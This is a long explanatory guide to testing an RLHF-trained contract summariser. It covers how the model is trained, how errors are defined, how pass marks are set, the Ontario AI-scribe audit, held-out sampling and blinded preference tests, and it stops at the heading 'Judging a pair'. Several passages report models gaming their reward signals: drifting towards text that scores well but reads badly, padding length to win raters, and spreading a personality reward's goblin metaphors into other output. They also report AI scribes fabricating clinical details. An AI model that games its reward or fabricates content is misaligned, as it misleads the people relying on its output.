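# Testing the reliability of a summarisation model trained on human feedback before business users rely on it

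## How a summariser is trained on human feedback, and what reliability means for it

A summariser is a language model that turns a source document, such as a contract or meeting transcript, into a shorter text. Businesses use summarisers so that staff can act on a long document without reading all of it. Developers commonly train these models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge which outputs they prefer and training makes similar outputs more likely. People tend to like the resulting summaries, but the summaries can still be incorrect or incomplete, so they need separate tests for these faults before a business depends on them.

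In a hypothetical example, a vendor supplies 40 businesses with a model that summarises supplier contracts, and the model writes 50,000 summaries a month. A purchasing manager at one of these businesses reads a summary, decides whether to renew or cancel the contract, and may never open the contract itself. What the manager can expect from the summary depends first on what the model's training rewarded.

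### The training method

The best-known early case is *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), in which OpenAI researchers trained models to summarise Reddit posts. Each post came with a short summary by its author, which the researchers used as the reference summary. They kept 123,169 posts whose reference summaries were 24 to 48 tokens (words or pieces of words) long.

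The researchers started with a language model trained to predict the next word of internet text, then fine-tuned it to imitate the reference summaries, a method called supervised learning. This training objective doesn't distinguish important errors, such as a made-up fact, from unimportant ones, such as an unexpected synonym. The researchers then used human feedback, in three steps, to teach the model this distinction.

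The researchers showed raters pairs of summaries of the same post, some written by models and some by people, and asked them to pick the better one. The raters were paid contractors whom the researchers trained and monitored. Their written instructions listed six qualities of a good summary and gave more weight to those near the top. Accuracy was third, after essence and clarity. The published dataset contains 64,832 comparisons.

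**The reward model.** A second model then learned to predict the raters' choices. It began as a copy of the fine-tuned summariser, with a new output layer that produces a single number, the reward, instead of text. Training minimised this loss:

$$\text{loss}(r_\theta) = -E\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_i) - r_\theta(x, y_{1-i})\big)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the post, $y_i$ is the summary the rater chose, $y_{1-i}$ is the one the rater rejected, and $r_\theta$ is the reward model with parameters $\theta$. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts any number into a probability, and $E$ is the average over all comparisons. For each comparison, the formula subtracts the rejected summary's score from the chosen summary's score, converts the difference into the probability that a rater would choose as this one did, and takes the negative logarithm. If the chosen summary scores two points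 higher, the predicted probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If it scores two points lower, the probability is 0.12 and the loss is 2.13. Training adjusts the parameters to make such wrong predictions rarer.

The loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding ten points to every score would leave it unchanged. Zero therefore has no natural meaning, and the researchers set it at the average score of the reference summaries. In testing, this means a reward score can rank one summary against another but can't show whether either is good enough to act on. If both summaries in a pair leave out the same important fact, the rater still picks one, and the reward model learns nothing about the missing fact from that comparison.

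**Reinforcement learning.** In the last step the summariser writes a summary, the reward model scores it as a whole, and an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusts the summariser so that high-scoring summaries become more probable. OpenAI ran a million such rounds. The quantity that PPO maximises has two parts:

$$R(x, y) = r_\theta(x, y) - \beta \log\left[\frac{\pi^{\text{RL}}(y|x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y|x)}\right]$$

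The first part is the reward. The second is a penalty that compares how probable the summary $y$ is under the summariser in training, $\pi^{\text{RL}}$, with how probable it was under the supervised model it started from, $\pi^{\text{SFT}}$. The penalty grows on average as the summariser moves further from its starting point, and $\beta$ sets its weight. Stiennon and colleagues used a $\beta$ of 0.05. In their final 1.3-billion-parameter model, the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities averaged 18, which makes an average penalty of 0.9 points. Since differences in reward are log odds, 0.9 points corresponds to odds of about 2.5 to 1 in a rater's choice. The penalty preserves some variety in the output and keeps the summaries close to the kind the reward model was trained on, which, if the penalty is large enough, stops the summariser from drifting towards text that scores well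 but reads badly.

The source document influences this process only to the extent that the raters considered it. *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes an earlier OpenAI project in which the researchers asked raters only to ensure accuracy. The raters preferred sentences copied wholesale from the source. The summarisers therefore learned to copy, which was fairly harmless but not something anyone had asked for.

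### What the 2020 study found

The main measure was the win rate, the share of comparisons in which raters chose the model's summary over the reference summary. The 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback reached 61%, while a supervised model about ten times larger reached 43%. A 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback reached about 70%, according to *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, OpenAI's shorter account of the study. Part of that 70% came from length, because raters tended to prefer longer summaries and the models learned to write them. A statistical correction for length lowered the win rate to about 65%.

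Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) later rebuilt the training process from scratch with openly available models and again found large gains that grew with model size. Their models of 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters outperformed the 1.3-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had released.

So human feedback worked, and for this task it improved summaries more than a tenfold increase in model size did. It is less clear what this implies about the quality of any single summary. The reference summaries were written by Reddit users for their own posts, and OpenAI acknowledged that they were not of the highest possible quality. Even so, the smaller model lost to them in 39% of comparisons. When raters marked summaries on a seven-point scale, they gave full marks for overall quality to 45% of the larger model's summaries and 23% of the reference summaries. The human-feedback models scored higher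 than the supervised ones on every quality that the raters marked, with the largest gain in coverage, meaning how much of the important information a summary includes.

### How today's business models differ

The 2020 model only summarised, whereas a vendor today would more probably build on a general model and instruct it to summarise. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, for example, presents a single model for coding, knowledge work and problem-solving. Human preferences still matter in training such models, and the newsletter Interconnects describes human feedback and related kinds of preference tuning as "absolutely central to current models". But they are now one source of reward among several. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explains that it weighs whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them, and that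 the relative weight of these signals shapes the finished model's behaviour.

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes two kinds of reward now in use besides human feedback. Verifiable rewards suit mathematics and code, where a program can compare an answer with a known solution. Rubric rewards suit open-ended work. Developers write explicit criteria, a language model judges the output against each one, and a formula combines the verdicts into a score. According to *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), reward models built on preferences apply almost anywhere but can be opaque, while verifiable rewards are reliable but need outcomes that a machine can check. A contract summary has no known solution to compare it with, so preferences, rubrics or a mixture of the two probably shaped how a general model summarises.

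The Chinese developer DeepSeek has moved further from the 2020 recipe. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company dropped the separate reward model that outputs a single number. For tasks that are hard to verify, the network that writes the answers also judges them, using rubrics and only a small set of human annotations. DeepSeek trained more than ten specialist models in this general way, then trained one general model to reproduce their behaviour. The company reports that the scoring is highly robust. Still, a network that grades its own kind of writing could miss the same errors it tends to make, so a vendor who builds on such a model has reason to want judgements from outside it.

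When training uses several reward signals, a reward intended for one use can also affect another. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the company's models started mentioning goblins and similar creatures in their metaphors because of a reward meant for an optional "Nerdy" personality. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, but during training the mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples that did not use it. A goblin in a contract summary would be easy to spot, but a reward for confident or agreeable chat might affect summaries in ways that are harder to see. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) notes that developers often document these practices only in part, so the vendor may know little about which rewards the developer used.

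### The model card

OpenAI released the 1.3-billion-parameter version of its 2020 summariser with a model card, a short document that sets out what a model is for and where it may fail. OpenAI's *Model Card* (2020) lists AI researchers as the main intended users. It lists Reddit posts and news articles as the main material because OpenAI had evaluated the model only on those. OpenAI recognised that people might also try the model on search results, product reviews or longer documents, but expected its performance there to vary more.

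OpenAI wrote that nobody should use the model in another domain until someone had evaluated its performance there. It ruled out non-English text. It advised against fully automated summarisation in safety-critical or other high-stakes settings, and against any system that interacts with people unless the deployer had first studied the biases relevant to that use. The model could produce toxic or biased summaries, and OpenAI had not measured how often.

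When OpenAI measured accuracy, raters gave 7% of the model's summaries a score of 4 or less out of 7. OpenAI expected a higher figure on unfamiliar kinds of text. Under the instructions Stiennon and colleagues gave their raters, a 4 meant that the summary made at least one substantial statement that was missing from the post or contradicted it. A summary with any unsupported statement, however small, could score no more than 5, so the 7% leaves out summaries whose only faults were minor. It also leaves out missing information, which raters marked separately under coverage. The summaries were also very short, and longer ones contain more statements that could be wrong.

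In the card, OpenAI did not endorse any commercial application "without further testing of the performance and bias in the specific domain". If a business went ahead after such testing, OpenAI recommended that it also make very clear to readers that an algorithm, not a person, had written the summaries.

The invented vendor could not have used this model within the terms of its card, because supplier contracts are neither Reddit posts nor news, and the model could take in only 512 tokens, perhaps the first page of a contract. Length is not a problem for current models, but the card's other main caution applies to them as much as it did in 2020: training on human feedback can move a model towards a behaviour that people have already defined, but it does not determine what that behaviour should be. Someone therefore has to decide what counts as a bad summary of a contract.

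### Errors and reliability

Four terms cover most of what can go wrong.

- A **fabrication** is a statement in the summary that the source document does not support. The summary mentions a 5% discount for early payment, and the contract offers none.
- An **omission** is the absence of something the reader needed from the source document. The contract renews for another year unless the customer gives 90 days' notice, and the summary leaves this out.
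- A **material error** is a fabrication, omission or distortion (a real term, wrongly reported) that could change what the reader does. The contract allows 30 days for payment, the summary gives 60, and the customer pays late.
- A **severe error** is a material error whose likely result is serious loss or harm. The summary tells the manager that the customer may cancel at any time, when the contract commits it to five years of minimum purchases. The manager cancels, and the company owes the balance.

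Whether an error is material depends on the reader. The missing renewal clause matters a great deal to a manager deciding whether to keep a supplier, but makes no difference to a clerk who is only matching an invoice against the agreed price.

Reliability is therefore the rate of acceptable summaries, meaning those without a material error, for stated documents, readers and purposes, and not a property of the model alone. The same summariser may be reliable for clerks who check prices in short contracts but unreliable for managers who plan renewals from long ones. OpenAI's 7% came from an old model and a different kind of text, so it does not predict results on contracts. The number of faulty summaries also depends on volume. Even if only 1% of the vendor's summaries contained a material error, that would be 500 a month, or 12 to 13 for the average customer.

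One summariser can have higher average quality than another and still be less reliable. Suppose two summarisers each summarise the same 1,000 contracts, and careful raters mark every summary out of 7. Summariser A earns a 7 on 950 contracts but makes severe errors on the other 50 and earns a 1 on each. Summariser B's summaries are plain but acceptable, and each earns a 6. A has the higher average, 6.7 against 6.0, and wins 95% of direct comparisons, even though the raters noticed every error. Yet A's reliability is 95% and B's is 100%, and a manager who acts on summaries without opening the contracts would be better off with B.

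## Choosing the pass mark and the test documents

A vendor who calls a summariser "95% accurate" needs to specify which documents the figure covers, who reads the summaries and what counts as an error. The vendor should state all three in writing before testing starts, because once the results are known, it is tempting to define errors in a way that lets the product pass.

### Writing the claim

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describes a suitable order of work in its draft guidance, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), which covers AI models whose output companies use as evidence about the safety, effectiveness or quality of drugs. A company first defines the question the model will help to answer, then the model's "context of use", meaning its specific role and scope. It then assesses the risk, plans the tests, runs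 them, and records the results and any departures from the plan. Finally, it decides whether the model is adequate for that use. The FDA recommends matching the strictness of the acceptance criteria to the risk.

The same order works for a summariser. The table lists the points a claim should cover, with answers for the invented vendor.

| Point | Contract example |
|---|---|
| Documents | Every supplier contract that the 40 customers submit, for a total of 50,000 summaries a month |
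| Readers | Purchasing managers |
| Decision | Whether to renew or cancel the contract |
| Access to the source document | Available, but the manager may never open it |
| Material error | One that could change what the manager does, such as a wrong notice period |
| Severe error | One likely to cause serious loss, such as a missing five-year purchase commitment |
| Without the summariser | The manager reads the contract, or relies on a colleague's notes |
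| Pass marks | Material errors in at most 5% of summaries, severe errors in at most 1 in 1,000 |

A different answer in any row could call for a different pass mark. For example, a wrong notice period might delay lawyers by only a minute if they always had the contract open beside the summary, but a manager who relies on the summary alone could miss the deadline.

The row about working without the summariser matters because people also make mistakes when they summarise. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) audited three commercial AI scribes, programs that draft a doctor's note from a consultation, and found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of 565 notes. The audit had no clinicians' notes on the same consultations, so it could not show whether doctors would have done better. The paper cites one vendor's study that reported hallucinations in 31% of AI notes and 20%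 of physicians' notes. To claim that its summariser is as good as current practice, the contract vendor needs people to summarise some of the same contracts and raters to mark both sets under the same rules.

### Defining material and severe errors

*Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), a study of an AI system that answers questions about cancer patients' records, provides a useful threshold for serious errors. It defines an error as clinically significant if a clinician who relied on the answer would be expected to make a different management decision. By that definition, 33 of 469 answers (7.0%) contained a significant error. Similarly, an error in a contract summary would be significant if a purchasing manager who relied on the summary would act differently from one who knew the correct term.

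The threshold for counting an answer as wrong can have a large effect on the error rate. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), an automatic grader flagged 78 of 1,664 answers (4.7%) as incorrect. An oncologist reviewed those 78 and found 15 correct, 15 with insignificant errors and 48 with significant errors, so the rate of significant errors was 2.9%. If the pass mark allowed an error rate of up to 4%, the system would have failed on the first figure and passed on the second. Neither figure includes errors that the grader missed.

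*Better Call CLAUSE* (2025), a benchmark of altered contracts for testing language models, includes an example in which "shall" becomes "may" in a clause on overtime pay, making an obligation optional for management. A summary could make the same change to a supplier's duty to replace faulty parts. That would be a material error for a manager comparing suppliers, and a severe one if a factory depends on the parts. A misspelt street name in the supplier's address would usually be neither material nor severe. The vendor should include worked examples like these in the instructions for raters.

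Those instructions need to be part of the claim, because Fox and colleagues showed how much they can change the result. In their audit, one AI model searched the notes for possible errors, and a panel of models then decided which ones to count. The researchers had a model from the panel judge the 1,295 possible errors in 115 of the notes under two different instructions, using the same evidence. The strict instruction was to reject a possible error if there was any defensible reason to do so. The lenient one was to keep it if a reasonable reviewer would want it corrected, even if it was minor. The model kept 9.3% under the strict instruction and 79.0% under the lenient one, and the share of notes with at least one error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%.

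Fox and colleagues don't treat either figure as the true rate, so a 5% pass mark means little until the vendor has fixed how raters will mark. The marking rules should follow from the claim being tested. The contract vendor wants to count errors that could change what a manager does, so raters should not dismiss an error just because someone could defend the wording, or count every sentence they would have phrased differently.

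The contract vendor needs a separate rule for omissions, which it should set before marking begins. A summary might leave the notice period out of its section on renewal but mention it near the end under "other terms". Fox and colleagues examined 40 omissions that their panel had declined to count, and in 10 of them the missing fact appeared elsewhere in the note. The vendor could count a misplaced notice period as present or as missing, depending on whether managers read the whole summary.

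Grading severity also depends partly on judgement. When a physician graded 20 missing facts on the audit's written three-level scale, 70% of the grades matched the existing ones and the rest differed by one level. If the limit is 1 severe error in 1,000 summaries, grading one error a level too low can turn a fail into a pass. The vendor should therefore name in advance who settles disagreements.

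### Setting the numbers

A business needs a pass mark that reflects its own costs, so research papers are a poor source for one. *CARE* (2026) describes a system that flags likely errors in medical summaries. The researchers sensibly fixed their marking rules and risk levels before calibrating the system, but they call their main target of 15% "representative" and not clinically prescriptive.

One approach is to compare what a summary saves with what an error costs. Suppose a summary saves a manager 20 minutes of reading, and an ordinary material error takes five hours, or 300 minutes, to put right. If $p$ is the rate of such errors, the summariser saves time on balance only when

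$$300p < 20, \quad \text{or} \quad p < 6.7\%$$

A limit of 5% narrowly meets that condition. Since severe errors count as material too, a summariser at both limits makes ordinary material errors in 4.9% of summaries and severe errors in 0.1%. The ordinary errors take up 14.7 minutes per summary on average, which leaves 5.3 minutes of the original saving. At 1 severe error in 1,000 summaries, the remaining saving disappears if a severe error causes a loss worth more than about 88 hours of work. A wrongly cancelled five-year contract could easily cause a larger loss. On these assumptions, the limit of 1 in 1,000 is acceptable only if most of the severe errors cause smaller losses than that, or if someone catches many of them before a manager acts.

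Averages also don't show how the harm is distributed among customers. If error rates were at the limits, the vendor's 40 customers would together receive 2,500 summaries with material errors every month, 50 of them severe. The average customer would receive 62 or 63, including slightly more than one with a severe error. All 40 customers would share the time savings, but a single company would bear the loss from a wrongly cancelled contract. Customers therefore have good reason to ask for the pass marks and the reasoning behind them before they sign with the vendor.

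### Why accuracy needs its own minimum

A buyer usually cares about price, security and ease of use as well as accuracy. If the buyer adds the scores for these together, a good score on one can make up for a bad score on another. *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* (2026) gives a small example, in which summaries with dosing errors scored poorly on overall quality but highly on freedom from bias. Averaging the two scores would make a wrong dose look like a moderate fault.

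In Canada, the province of Ontario's procurement agency, Supply Ontario, created a list of approved AI scribes that doctors, nurse practitioners and other health professionals could buy. The province's Auditor General, Shelley Spence, examined the selection process in her May 2026 report, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government*.

Vendors first declared that their products met certain requirements. Supply Ontario then scored them out of 530 points. A vendor's presence in Ontario was worth up to 159 points (30%), and the accuracy of its medical notes up to 20 (4%). Approval required 371 points, but no criterion in this stage had a minimum score. A vendor could score zero for accuracy and still win approval with 73% of the remaining points. The Auditor General found that a vendor could be approved even if it scored zero for accuracy, system security and bias controls together.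 The 20 approved vendors scored an average of 12 out of 20 for accuracy.

To test accuracy, Supply Ontario gave every vendor the same two recordings of simulated consultations. The vendors generated the notes themselves, offline, and signed a statement that they had not edited them. Medical professionals from OntarioMD and Ontario Health, two organisations involved in the procurement, then judged whether the notes were accurate and complete. They found faults in the notes from all 20 approved systems:

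- Nine systems fabricated information. Some notes included referrals for therapy or blood tests that nobody had mentioned in the recordings. Others stated that there were "no masses found" or that the patient had anxiety, although the recordings contained no discussion of either.
- Twelve systems recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed.
- Seventeen systems missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests, and six did so across both.

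These figures count systems, not notes, so 12 systems out of 20 does not mean that 60% of notes named the wrong drug. Every vendor received the same recordings, so one drug name that was hard to hear could account for many of the 12. The figures do show that Supply Ontario had evidence of serious errors before approval, and that its scoring gave this evidence little influence.

The offline procedure was another weakness. The Auditor General warned that a vendor could process a recording several times or alter the notes. If a scribe made an error in half its notes, a vendor that ran it five times on the same recording would have a 97% chance of getting at least one error-free note to submit. A test should run the product once, with the settings that customers will use.

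The Auditor General made five recommendations about the scribes:

| Recommendation | Supply Ontario's response |
|---|---|
| Give more weight to security, privacy, bias and accuracy, and set minimum scores for them | Disagreed about the weights, agreed to set minimums |
| Adopt best practice from other jurisdictions, and have the software make users confirm that they have reviewed each note | Agreed, and will study whether mandatory confirmation is feasible |
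| Obtain independent security reports from vendors, and check what they contain | Agreed |
| Require evidence of bias testing, or do the testing itself | Agreed |
| Require live demonstrations | Agreed, and will "consider" using them |

Supply Ontario defended its weights by saying that the mandatory and scored criteria together gave these subjects enough weight. For accuracy, the minimum is the more important part of the recommendation, because even if accuracy had carried 25% of the points, a vendor with full marks elsewhere could have scored zero for it and still reached the 70% needed for approval. When Supply Ontario agreed to minimums, it said they would ensure an emphasis on security and privacy but did not mention accuracy.

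The contract vendor should keep its two pass marks separate from everything else it measures. If 7% of summaries contain a material error, the summariser fails, no matter how cheap it is or how much people like the writing.

### The clinicians' defence

Glauser (2026), in *AI Scribes Move Quickly Into Canadian Care Settings*, reported that physicians objected to the audit because it did not take into account that they are expected to review the notes. Henry Li, an emergency physician who helped develop an AI scribe, said that the tests dated from 2024 and that models had since become much more accurate. He added that doctors remain responsible for checking every note, as they were when someone else typed the notes they dictated. Will Falk, a consultant quoted in Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026), made a similar point: "Every serious deployment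 assumes clinician review of AI generated notes."

The doctors also described benefits. Nihal Haque, a geriatrician, told Glauser that the scribe let him look at patients instead of his laptop and got him home 30 minutes earlier. Glauser cites a US study of 263 physicians in which the burnout rate fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with a scribe. Canada later ran a national programme in which outside advisers took part in vendor testing and live demonstrations. According to the C.D. Howe Institute's *Scaling Up* (2026), an independent evaluation of the programme found that about 90% of clinicians considered the tool valuable and about three-quarters saved time.

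Danyaal Raza and Sheryl Spithoff, two other doctors who use scribes, argued in Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run, Supply Ontario has lessons to learn* that the most significant finding was Supply Ontario's reliance on vendors' self-reporting. For example, 11 of the 20 approved vendors had supplied no independent security audit report.

The benefits are a good reason to use scribes, but they don't measure accuracy. Li's point about newer models is a reason to test the current version and to state which version a claim covers, but it doesn't show that the errors have gone. Most of the notes in the audit by Fox and colleagues date from August 2026, and two of the three products still described physical examinations in notes of telephone consultations. The audit used different recordings and a different standard, so its results can't be compared directly with the Ontario figures.

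The argument for relying on human review is stronger for doctors than for purchasing managers. A doctor took part in the consultation and can compare the note with memory. Haque noticed that a scribe had changed a patient's country from Iran to Iraq, and had recorded that a patient who had two drinks a week didn't drink. A manager who has never read the contract can't check a summary of it from memory. Whether human review works well enough to replace some testing is a separate question, but a vendor can't assume it does for readers who don't see the source.

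### Drawing the test documents

Ontario's test used only two recordings, which is too few to measure reliability. A scribe that makes errors in 30% of its notes has a 49% chance of producing two error-free notes in a row. The recordings were also simulated, so even a larger set might not have resembled real consultations.

The contract vendor can avoid both problems by drawing its test documents at random from all the contracts that customers submitted over a recent period, such as three months. Staff who choose contracts by hand may favour tidy ones without meaning to. The vendor also uses each file exactly as the customer uploaded it, even if the scan is crooked or pages are missing.

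Documents that testers write themselves can make the failure rate look too high or too low. Fox and colleagues found verified failures in 43.4% of notes from recorded British consultations between real clinicians and actors. They also wrote 30 scenarios with deliberate traps for the scribes. They thought the traps might inflate the error rate, but only 18.3% of the resulting notes contained a failure. The figure was 13.5% for ten scenarios whose writer did not know about the traps. Constructed documents are useful for examining a particular kind of failure, but they can't provide the overall rate in the claim.

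A customer that submits a fifth of all contracts will supply about a fifth of a random sample of summaries. The sample estimates how often the vendor's summaries contain errors overall, but a small customer with unusual contracts may have a much higher error rate. The vendor should record which customer each test contract came from so that it can look for such differences.

### Keeping the test held-out

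A test document is held out if the vendor has kept it out of training, tuning and model selection. Leakage occurs when information from test documents reaches the summariser, or the people adjusting it, before the test. The summariser then does better on the test than it will on new contracts.

The vendor removes from the test documents any copies or near-copies of material it used in development. For example, a renewed contract often repeats last year's text with new dates, and a draft may differ from the signed version by a single clause.

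One company's contracts often share a template, so if the vendor's engineers adjusted the summariser's instructions while looking at some of them, the rest are no longer a fair test. The vendor can keep all the contracts from some customers out of development and report the results for those customers separately. Those results also give the best indication of how the summariser will perform for a new customer.

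**By date.** The vendor tests on contracts that customers submitted after the last change to the summariser. If the summariser is built on another company's general model, the vendor should also prefer contracts signed after that model's training data ended. The vendor may not know what that company trained the model on, and the data could well include public collections of contracts. Private contracts are safer, provided the vendor hasn't sent them to that company under terms that allow training.

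Fox and colleagues drew some consultations from a public dataset. They had already used its training portion to develop an earlier tool, so they excluded that portion from the audit.

Leakage can also happen through repeated testing. Suppose the vendor tries ten versions of its instructions on 500 test contracts, and every version has a true error rate of 6%. If the versions make their errors independently, the best of the ten will, by chance, show an error rate of about 4.4% on average, and the vendor will believe it has met the 5% pass mark. In practice the versions would tend to fail on the same contracts, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. The vendor should choose between versions on one set of contracts and run the final test on another. If the summariser fails and the engineers study its errors to fix it, the next test needs new contracts.

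### Testing difficult contracts separately

A stratum is a group of documents that the vendor samples and reports on separately. Long, amended, scanned and non-English contracts should each be a separate stratum, because each can cause errors that the others don't. In a long contract, an exception may appear 80 pages after the rule it modifies. A poor scan can turn a 1 into a 7 before the text reaches the summariser. A summariser that handles English well may mistranslate a legal term that has no English equivalent.

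Amended contracts are a particular concern because the summariser has to work out which terms still apply. Suppose a 2022 contract requires 90 days' notice and a 2024 amendment reduces this to 30. A summary that gives 90 days is wrong, even though it repeats a sentence from the source document. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) says that incorporating amendments into a master contract is an added challenge for language models. *Streamlining Industrial Contract Management with Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (2025) reports that a system for reviewing contract revisions had difficulty with fine-grained changes such as a larger budget or a new milestone date. Neither work measured errors in summaries of amended contracts, so they justify a separate test but don't predict its result. For this stratum, the source document must include the original contract and every amendment.

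In the example, amended contracts make up 5% of volume, or 2,500 summaries a month. The overall rate of material errors is therefore

$$p_{\text{overall}} = 0.05 \times p_{\text{amended}} + 0.95 \times p_{\text{other}}$$

If 40% of the summaries of amended contracts contained a material error and 3% of the others did, the overall rate would be 4.85% and the summariser would pass. The severe-error limit has the same weakness. One severe error in 1,000 summaries is 50 a month, and if all 50 were in summaries of amended contracts, 1 in 50 of those summaries would contain one. Managers rely on summaries of amended contracts as much as on any others, so there is little reason to accept a lower standard for them.

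A random sample of 400 contracts would include only about 20 amended ones. The vendor therefore has to draw extra amended contracts and then weight each stratum by its true share of volume when it calculates the overall rate. The same applies to any other group that is rare but important. The Ontario audit found a related fault in the testing of a facial recognition service that verifies people's identity. The vendor's test sample was too small and did not represent the province's population.

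### Keeping customers' contracts confidential

Supplier contracts contain prices, personal names and terms that a competitor would like to see. The vendor needs each customer's permission to use the contracts for testing, and the agreement should state who will read them, where the vendor will store them and when it will delete them. If the vendor will use an outside company's model to help check the summaries, the agreement has to cover that too. Fox and colleagues warn that running their method on real consultations would send complete transcripts and notes to two model providers.

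Removing names protects confidentiality but can damage the test if the vendor does it carelessly. For their own method, Fox and colleagues advise replacing names in the source and the summary together instead of blanking them out. Otherwise a rater can't tell whether the summariser has named the wrong party. The vendor should give each company its own invented name, use that name throughout, and leave dates, amounts and notice periods unchanged, because these are the details most likely to affect a manager's decision.

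Some customers will refuse to share their contracts. If they are mostly banks or defence companies, the remaining sample may contain simpler contracts than the vendor's full workload, which would make the measured error rate too low. The vendor can offer to have raters work inside the customer's own systems so that the contracts never leave them. If a customer still refuses, the vendor should state that its reliability claim does not cover that customer's contracts.

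## Running a held-out human preference test

In a preference test, raters see two summaries of the same contract and choose the better one without knowing which summariser wrote which. The contract vendor would run such a test to find out whether purchasing managers would prefer a new summariser to their current one. The error rates in the vendor's claim need to be measured separately, since a rater may well prefer a summary that contains a mistake.

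For this test the vendor draws ten contracts from each of its 40 customers, 400 in all, and holds them out of development. Stiennon and colleagues took the same precaution by excluding from the final evaluation the 1,913 posts they had used to choose between versions of their models.

### Choosing the baseline

In each pair, raters compare the model's summary with a baseline summary. The win rate depends on the baseline as much as on the summariser, and there are three obvious candidates for the baseline.

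Using the current model as the baseline suits a decision about whether to upgrade. The comparison can't show that either model is good, because a mediocre summariser will easily beat a poor one.

Including a human summary in the test shows how the summariser compares with a colleague's notes, provided the human summary is of a realistic standard. When Stiennon and colleagues tested their models on news articles, they used the "highlights" that news sites print beside a story as the human summaries. Raters gave the highlights an average of 5.54 out of 7 for overall quality, but gave 6.23 to a baseline that copied the first three sentences of the article. The researchers suspected a mistake, so they looked at the 20 cases, out of 143, in which raters had preferred the copied sentences by three points or more. In 13 of the 20, the highlights left out a key point, often because their writer assumed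 that the reader had seen the headline. In 10, they contained information that was not in the article.

*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared five models from early 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with human summaries of novels, research papers, news, scientific talks and European Union laws. Raters ranked the human summary higher in 66% to 90% of pairings, depending on the model and the material. The human lead in informativeness and faithfulness grew when people wrote new summaries for the study. This is the opposite of the 2020 result, in which models beat the summaries that Reddit users had written for their own posts. Much of the difference is probably due to who wrote the human summaries. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026), guidance for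 outside evaluators from a network of ten governments' AI bodies, recommends that human baselines be statistically robust, so one colleague's notes on five contracts would not be enough.

The test can compare the model's summaries with simple extracts. For contracts, a program could copy the clauses on price, term, renewal and notice word for word. An extract made this way can omit details, but it won't contain fabrications such as a discount that isn't in the contract. If managers like the extract about as much as the summary, the vendor has little reason to accept the summary's risk of fabrications.

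The vendor in the example uses its current model as the baseline because its managers already rely on it. The vendor could add an extract as a second baseline for a smaller set of contracts.

### Blinding and randomising the pairs

The vendor gives both summaries the same font and headings and removes anything that names the model. A program then places the new model's summary on the left for a random half of the contracts, so a habit of favouring the left-hand text helps neither model. It also shuffles the contracts for each rater, because one customer's contracts might otherwise always come last, when raters are tired.

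Even so, raters can recognise a model by its writing style. In *GDPval*, an OpenAI study of professional work, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked experts to compare unlabelled documents by people and AI models. The researchers removed model names from the files but left the style unchanged. They noted that OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok. Rewriting the summaries to hide such signs would mean testing text that customers will never receive. The vendor can instead ask raters, after they finish, to guess which summaries came from the new model. If they guess right much more than half the time, their expectations about the new model may have influenced their choices.

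Raters also need to know as little as possible about the comparison. Liu and colleagues did not tell their raters how many systems they were judging or that a person had written one of the summaries.

### Recruiting raters

The raters should resemble the people who will read the summaries, in this case purchasing managers. In *GDPval*, people judged work from their own occupation, and the 44 occupations included buyers and purchasing agents. General crowd workers are cheaper but may want different things from a summary. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) cites earlier studies in which crowd workers' scores for summaries did not correlate with experts' scores.

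However, managers who use the current summariser every day will recognise its style and may prefer it because they are used to it. The vendor could recruit some raters from companies that are not yet customers and compare the two groups' results.

Nobody who supplied feedback for training should take part in the test. Training has already adjusted the summariser to those people's tastes, so their approval mostly shows that the training worked. In the 2020 study, the same workforce appears to have supplied the training comparisons and judged the finished models, so the published win rates may be higher than new raters would have given. The vendor should also exclude any customer's staff whose thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks it used for tuning. A vendor that builds on another company's general model can't know who rated that model's outputs, but it can at least keep its own training raters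 and test raters separate.

### Training raters

*Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025), a study of how doctors score summaries of patient records, describes a training process that would work for contracts. Three senior physicians marked three example cases, which served as reference material in a live training session. The raters, five junior and two senior doctors, spent the following days practising, asking questions and raising disagreements. They then marked three more cases independently, and the researchers confirmed that the raters agreed before giving them the full set.

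Other researchers select raters as well as training them. Stiennon and colleagues paid candidates to judge a shared set of summaries, immediately explained the researchers' own choice on some of them, and kept those who met a minimum standard for speed and agreement. Liu and colleagues had experts with doctorates score 20 samples from each collection and admitted only candidates whose scores correlated with the experts' at 0.65 or higher on every quality. 167 of the 787 candidates passed.

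Selecting raters who agree with the experts removes careless people, but it also removes careful people who disagree. The resulting panel will show high agreement, but may no longer resemble the readers it represents. For a preference test, the vendor might do better to exclude raters for reasons unrelated to taste. For example, it could include a few summaries of the wrong contract and drop anyone who prefers them.

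Careless raters are more likely to hide a difference than to create one. If readers would prefer the new model's summary 70% of the time, but raters choose at random in a fifth of comparisons, the measured win rate falls to 66%.

### Judging a pair

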